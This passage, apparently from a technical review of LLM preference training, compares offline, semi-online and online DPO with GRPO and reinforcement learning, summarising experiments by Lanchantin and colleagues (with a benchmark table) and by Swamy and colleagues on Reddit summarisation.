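Online DPO matched reinforcement learning on IFEval, even though its judge rated only helpfulness and reinforcement learning used programs that checked the constraints. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the algorithm, because reinforcement learning used about one million responses to a mixture of mathematics, code, instruction and other tasks, while online DPO sampled about 1.9 million responses to a different set of prompts. The recipes for offline and online DPO also differ in judge, learning rate and form of loss.

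Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used the same rewards for DPO and GRPO, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained separate models for mathematics, with a program checking answers, and for general instructions, with a reward model. In offline DPO, all responses came from the starting model. Semi-online DPO updated the model that generated responses every few steps, and online DPO did so at every step. GPT-4o judged the last two benchmarks. (Two column headings in the paper's main table appear to be swapped, so the figures here follow a later table.)

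| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Training on fresh responses mattered much more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. Online DPO scored higher than GRPO on AlpacaEval 2 but lower on Arena-Hard. In mathematics, DPO did just as well when the generator was up to 100 steps out of date, but the same lag made training unstable on general instructions. The offline responses came from the model as it was at the start of training, so the gap between offline and online training reflects how far the model had moved since then, not the use of another model's text.

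Skills did not transfer well between general instruction following and mathematics. Online DPO on general instructions lowered the MATH-500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, while training on mathematics raised the AlpacaEval 2 score only from 32.0 to 36.2. Training on the two tasks together improved performance on both.

Adding a supervised term for the preferred response did not help in mathematics. Lanchantin and colleagues attribute this to the preferred responses not having lost much probability, which is consistent with the idea that on-policy pairs cause less displacement. Online training in mathematics also made the next-token distributions much narrower, under both DPO and GRPO. Keeping the reference model fixed during this training made extremely short responses more likely, although in theory a fixed reference should hold the model closer to its starting behaviour.

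Swamy and colleagues tested their equivalence theorem on Reddit summarisation with Pythia models. They trained a reward model from the same checkpoint and on the same human comparisons as offline DPO, adding only one linear layer. For online DPO, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, used the reward model to pick the best and worst, and applied the DPO loss with the same settings and number of steps. Online DPO clearly outperformed offline DPO, even though it used no extra human labels and the team had extensively tuned the offline version.

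This result does not contradict the theorem, which assumes exact optimisation, but the theorem does not predict what happens in ordinary runs. Swamy and colleagues argue that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, which would make the reward easier to learn than the policy. They found that reward models much smaller than the policy were almost as good as larger ones at choosing the best of several summaries. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely improved online DPO, so extra training data probably do not explain the result.

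Another of their tests is less convincing. When all the training summaries came from the supervised model, online DPO starting from that model only matched offline DPO. A further online round starting from the offline DPO model improved the results, but it also used that model as the new reference. Updating the reference has an effect similar to lowering β, which could explain some of the gain.

Swamy and colleagues report that comparisons from 2024 also favoured online methods. At least one compared offline DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard RLHF algorithm at the time, so both the algorithm and the source of the responses differed. The later experiments suggest that the source of the responses explains much of the advantage attributed to reinforcement learning in such comparisons.
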